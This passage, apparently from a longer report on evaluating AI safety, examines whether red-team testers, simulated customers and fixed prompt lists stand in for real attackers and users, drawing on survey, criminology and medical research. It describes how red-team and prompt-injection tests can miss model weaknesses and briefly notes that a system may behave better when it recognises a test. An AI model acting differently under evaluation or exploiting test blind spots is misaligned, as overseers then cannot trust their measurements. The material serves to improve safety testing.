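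Supporters of inoculation make a similar argument about scale. Van der Linden and colleagues paid $8.25 per thousand showings of their Instagram advert, so even a small benefit per person could be cheap. Van der Linden writes in *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* that Google's campaigns reached most social media users in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, but that their effectiveness varied a good deal between cultures.

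The total number of people reached doesn't show who they are. *Countering Misinformation*, a 2023 review, warns that this kind of training may not reach the relevant people. Instagram shows adverts mainly to users it predicts will respond, and someone drawn to extremist material may not be among them.

Suppose a country has 10 million social media users, and a recruiter could persuade 1,000 of them. A campaign reaches 60% of users but only 10% of those 1,000, and it helps five in every 100 people it reaches. It would help about 300,000 people, but only five of the 1,000. The average effect would look the same whether it helped five of those 1,000 or 50.

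Van der Linden hopes that training enough people could produce herd immunity, so that falsehoods can no longer spread. This is the best argument for training people who aren't at much risk, because herd immunity could protect those who never see an advert. The argument makes sense for rumours, which need many people to pass them on, but not for private messages from a recruiter, who doesn't need anyone to share them.

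## How evaluators check whether a proxy stands for its target

The most direct way to check a proxy is to run the same test on the real target, which is how several transfer failures in the earlier cases came to light. The calibration error for simulated customers and OpenAI's comparison of its forecasts with real use are both examples of this check. When evaluators can't reach enough of the target group, they can reweight the stand-ins' results or correct them with a few results from real members. They can also check, without real attackers, whether a test distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones.

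### Running the same test on both groups

Suppose a company is testing a new filter for its chatbot and wants to know whether paid testers are good stand-ins for fraudsters. It persuades some convicted fraudsters to take part too. Half of each group attacks the chatbot with the filter on, and the other half attacks it with the filter off.

| | Success without filter | Success with filter | Effect |
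|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (200 per version) | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Fraudsters (50 per version) | 50% | 42% | −8 points |

The two effects differ by 12 points, but the difference is not statistically significant (95% interval: about −9 to 33). This does not show that the testers are good stand-ins, because the data are also consistent with the filter having no effect on fraudsters. The company should decide beforehand how large a difference it can tolerate, then check whether the whole interval stays within that limit. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take nearly 1,400 people in each of the four cells. Even then, the company would be assuming that fraudsters who agree to take part behave like those who don't.

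Survey researchers have made many such comparisons, with encouraging results. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans with repeats on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They estimated the effects separately for up to 16 groups, such as women, conservatives and people over 60. The two samples differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%), where chance alone would produce about 20. No group showed significant effects in opposite directions in an original experiment and its repeat.

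The likely explanation is that people responded much alike, so it hardly mattered whom researchers asked. Most groups' effects were close to the average for the whole experiment, and the groups that responded most strongly in the original were usually not the strongest in the repeat. Coppock and colleagues suggest being more suspicious of claims that a treatment affects some people differently from others. Their suggestion is another reason to doubt the subgroup reversal in the study of messages against ISIS, although they did not look at need for closure.

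People who avoid researchers might still differ from those who take part in studies. *Generalizing toward nonrespondents* partly addresses this, reporting that survey experiments had broadly similar effects on eager and reluctant participants. But people who are reluctant to fill in a questionnaire aren't necessarily hiding a crime, so the finding may not apply to people who are.

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) similarly compared ordinary citizens with political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the experimental effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 paired comparisons (12%). This runs against a long-standing criticism that little can be learned about decision-makers from experiments on the public.

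Some of that agreement may mean very little, because the two groups will appear to respond alike if a treatment affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, removed placebos and other unsuitable comparisons and pooled similar ones, which raised the share of treatments with different effects on elites and the public to 23%. Only 28 of the remaining treatments had a significant effect on the public, and elites responded differently to 12 of those (43%). Of the 30 that had a significant effect on elites, the public responded differently to 19 (63%).

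Guntermann and Lenz warn that these numbers are too small for strong conclusions. The differences may also look larger than they are, because selecting significant results from small samples favours effects inflated by luck, and the other group is unlikely to have had the same luck. Still, the same problem could easily arise in AI safety. A jailbreak that works for neither testers nor criminals would count as perfect agreement, but it would not show whether the two groups do equally well with a jailbreak that works.

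These comparisons also changed only the people. Both groups got the same treatment and questions, whereas a safety test often replaces the attacker, the task and the measure of harm at once.

### Students and prisoners

Research on crime comes closer to the problem of attackers. Criminologists often test theories of crime by describing a situation to university students and asking how likely they would be to break the law. Bouffard, Bry and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond the "Science of Sophomores"*, put the same questions to students and to young offenders in institutions, and found that the two groups considered different consequences and weighed them differently.

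*Deciphering Decision-Making* (Niebuhr, 2019) summarises some results from comparing students with offenders. When asked about shoplifting, 48% of the students but only 16% of the offenders mentioned that they would feel guilty. When asked about sexual coercion, male students who expected worse consequences said they were less likely to do it, but the offenders' answers showed no such pattern. The offenders were younger than the students, so age may explain part of the difference.

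Bouffard and Exum (2013), in *Rational choice beyond the classroom*, got a different result when they surveyed 760 students and 1,013 prisoners about drunk driving. Despite very different backgrounds, the two groups named similar costs and benefits, thought them about equally likely and serious, and used them in similar ways when deciding what they would do.

Niebuhr then asked 112 male students and 428 men entering prison about three offences. The groups again reasoned alike about drunk driving. For a fight in a car park, several factors, including how serious the men thought the consequences would be, related differently to the two groups' answers. Most students put their chance of robbing a shop at zero, which left too little variation for a secure comparison. Niebuhr suggests that students and offenders become less alike as the crime becomes more serious.

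Three offences are too few to establish that, but it is plausible. Many students have driven after drinking too much, so a sample of students includes people who really face that decision, but very few who would consider robbing a shop. By the same reasoning, volunteers may be good stand-ins for people who ask a chatbot to help them cheat in an exam but poor ones for people who want to make a weapon.

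Tests on volunteers can also miss the effect of a useful deterrent. Bouffard and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which non-offenders had little interest in burglary, and changing the risk or the reward made little difference to them. If a company tested the threat of an account ban on such people, it would find no effect, because they didn't intend to do anything the threat could prevent.

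We should expect attackers to differ from their stand-ins, even though politicians mostly didn't. Coppock and colleagues point out that an unrepresentative sample can give the right average even if people respond differently, provided those differences are unrelated to who gets into the sample. That condition probably doesn't hold for attackers. People become attackers partly because they have a strong motive and don't give up easily, and the same traits affect what they do when a chatbot refuses.

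The prisoners were stand-ins too. The police had caught all of them, and they were describing what they would do in an imagined situation.

### Reweighting the stand-ins

When the proxy sample has the right kinds of people in the wrong proportions, evaluators can reweight it, as Yu and colleagues did with kinds of request. Let P(g) be the share of the target group that belongs to subgroup g, and let ȳ(g) be the average result for that subgroup in the proxy sample. The reweighted estimate is

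Σ P(g) × ȳ(g).

This is the same as giving each person in the sample the weight P(g)/Q(g), where Q(g) is the subgroup's share of the sample.

A red team might have 80 novices, who succeed 5% of the time, and 20 experts, who succeed 40% of the time, for an average success rate of 12%. If half of real attackers are experts, evaluators can match that mix by weighting each novice by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each expert by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated success rate for real attackers is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%.

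To reweight test results to match the target distribution of attacks, P, evaluators have to know P or at least state it. Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies often don't say which attacks their success rates are meant to represent, so those rates can't be reweighted to match them.

Adjusting for measured traits can work well when those traits explain the difference between the proxy and its target. Kertzer compared elites' and the public's answers to 1,504 questions about foreign policy between 1975 and 2018. Before adjustment, the correlation between the two groups' attitudes ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year. After adjustment for demographic characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the apparent difference in outlook came from the groups' different demographic makeup.

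The weak point is again the assumption that, within each subgroup, the stand-ins get the same results as the target. Suppose that success also depends on patience, which nobody measured, and that patient experts succeed 85% of the time and impatient ones 35%. Only 10% of the red team's experts are patient, so they average the 40% given above. Among real attackers, 60% of the experts are patient, so they average 65%. This raises the true average for all attackers to 35%, well above the reweighted 22.5%, and the red team's results contain no sign of the error.

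Measuring patience would help only a little. The red team has two patient experts, and they would have to represent 30% of all attackers, so each would get a weight of 15. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 testers would then provide about as much information as 20. If the team had no patient experts, the weight would be 0.3 divided by zero, and reweighting could not make up for their absence. Reweighting Niebuhr's students to resemble robbers would come close to this problem, since the few who gave any chance above zero would have to represent all the robbers.

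Reweighting the sample barely changes the result when people respond alike, as they did in most of Coppock's experiments. Evaluators need reweighting most when the response depends on the trait that makes someone an attacker, but the sample then probably contains too few people with that trait for reweighting to help much.

### Correcting many proxy results with a few real ones

Evaluators who can get a small number of real results can use them to correct a large number of cheap ones. One method, *prediction-powered inference*, compares the two on the same cases. Let f be the proxy result for a case and Y the real one. The estimate is

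(average of f over many cases) + (average of Y − f over the cases with real results).

The second term measures how far the proxy is off, on average, and corrects for it.

Suppose a company runs its customer-service agent on 2,000 tasks with simulated customers, and the agent succeeds on 75% of them. The company then runs another 200 tasks twice each, once with a simulated customer and once with a real one. The agent succeeds on 78% of these tasks with simulated customers and 66% with real ones. The simulated tests therefore overstate success by an average of 12 points, so the corrected estimate of the agent's success rate with real customers is 75 − 12 = 63%.

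The estimate from real customers alone would have been 66%. The corrected figure is lower because the agent did better with simulated customers on these 200 tasks than on the other 2,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly easier.

How much this correction improves precision depends on how often the proxy is right about individual cases. If the simulated and real customers got different results on 28 of the 200 tasks, with the agent succeeding only with the simulated customer on 26 and only with the real one on two, the 95% margin of error is about 5.3 points. With the real results alone it would be 6.6, and the company would need about 310 real customers to match the precision of the corrected estimate. If the results instead differed on 44 tasks, with the agent succeeding only with the simulated customer on 34 and only with the real one on 10, the average error would still be −12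 points, but the margin would be 6.6, so the 2,000 simulated conversations would not have improved precision.

A bad proxy therefore wastes money but doesn't bias the estimate. The company can use simulated customers without assuming that they behave like people, but it must assume that both sets of tasks, and the real customers, are random samples of the tasks and customers it cares about.

If the people recruited to correct a simulation don't represent its target users, the correction fixes the error for the recruits rather than for those users. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the simulated success rate was nearly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that recruited only Standard American English speakers would barely change its estimate and would believe it had checked the simulation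 against real people, but it would be just as wrong about African American Vernacular English speakers. Recruiting more Standard American English speakers would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate for the other group.

AI companies can meet the assumption for ordinary use by grading a random sample of live conversations. For attackers, the real cases are mostly banned accounts, which overrepresent people who are easy to catch. A company that knew its chance of catching each kind of offender could give more weight to those it rarely catches, but any kind it never catches would still be an empty subgroup, with no cases to weight.

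Rare harms are a further problem because a few hundred real conversations will probably contain none. The correction would then remove false alarms but almost certainly not reveal harms the proxy had missed.

### Testing the test

Evaluators can check whether a test detects anything by running it on a positive control, a system known to be unsafe. They also have to run it on a system known to be acceptable to find out whether the test can tell systems apart.

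Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the campaign fails to break a new system, the odds that the system is acceptable rise by a factor of

(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁).

If the campaign succeeds, the odds that the system is unsafe rise by a factor of q₁/q₀.

Kaur uses this to show why a high attack success rate can be worthless as evidence. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure multiplies the odds that a system is acceptable by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which Kaur expresses as 3.17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 9). A campaign that breaks 90% of both kinds looks just as powerful in a report that gives only its success rate against unsafe systems. But its failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.1 = 1 and its success by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so either outcome provides zero bits of evidence.

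| Breaks unsafe systems | Breaks acceptable systems | Shift towards "acceptable" if it fails | Shift towards "unsafe" if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1% | 1.2 | 20 |

The first three rows use Kaur's illustrative rates. The fourth is for an attack that rarely works, but its successes are stronger evidence than anything else in the table.

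A red team can end up in the third row by counting harmless answers as failures. For example, one of the lists described earlier includes tips on adult dating apps among its forbidden responses. If a red team scores answers that way, it will count nearly every useful chatbot as broken.

Kaur calculates that if an unsafe system fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one half as often, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence as one campaign from the first row. A campaign in which an expert sends 100 messages counts as one trial, because each message is based on the last reply. Repeating the trial requires a different person to start again with no shared notes.

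This makes q₁ and q₀ hard to measure. Suppose evaluators run ten separate campaigns against each control and break the unsafe one nine times and the acceptable one once. The 95% interval is about 56% to nearly 100% for q₁ and nearly 0% to about 45% for q₀. If q₁ is at the bottom of its interval and q₀ is at the top of its own, a failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.2 instead of 9. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder still, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

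The positive control also has to be unsafe in the way that worries the evaluator. A model with no safety training will fail almost any list of harmful requests, which shows only that the list can detect that kind of model. The same list could miss a model that helps with harmful requests only when they are presented as a story. Something similar happened when OpenAI replayed people's attacks from a prompt-injection competition. Some of the attacks had worked on GPT-5.1, so the set could detect a weakness, but it missed the weaknesses in GPT-5.6 that new automated attacks found.

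Kaur adds that a system may behave better when it recognises a test. If the new system does this and the control doesn't, q₁ will be too high, and a failed attack will reassure evaluators more than it should.

### When the outcome is the stand-in

Medical researchers have long had to decide when an easily measured outcome can replace the one that matters. A trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate outcome* that is quicker to observe, such as blood pressure or tumour size. As Kaur states the rule, a surrogate supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population.

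Evaluators need more than a correlation between a proxy and its target, because a proxy can predict the target without showing how an intervention will change it. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the beats, but a large randomised trial found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

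The corresponding question for AI is whether a change that improves a test score also reduces harm by a predictable amount. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did poorly by this standard. They were close to chance at predicting the direction of large changes in real use. GPT-5.4 scored perfectly on the prompts about non-violent crime, but the rate in real use barely changed.

The words "in the target population" add a further condition. Even if a test score perfectly predicted harmful replies to ordinary users, evaluators would need separate evidence before relying on it for attackers, who can look for requests the test left out.

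Too few biological attacks have occurred to validate any surrogate against real outcomes. Researchers can still check some of the intermediate steps, as Active Site did when it tested whether models that do well on biology questions also help novices with laboratory work. Such a check can show that a surrogate fails at an early step. If the surrogate passes, researchers must still rely on expert judgement for the later steps, from a laboratory sample to an outbreak.
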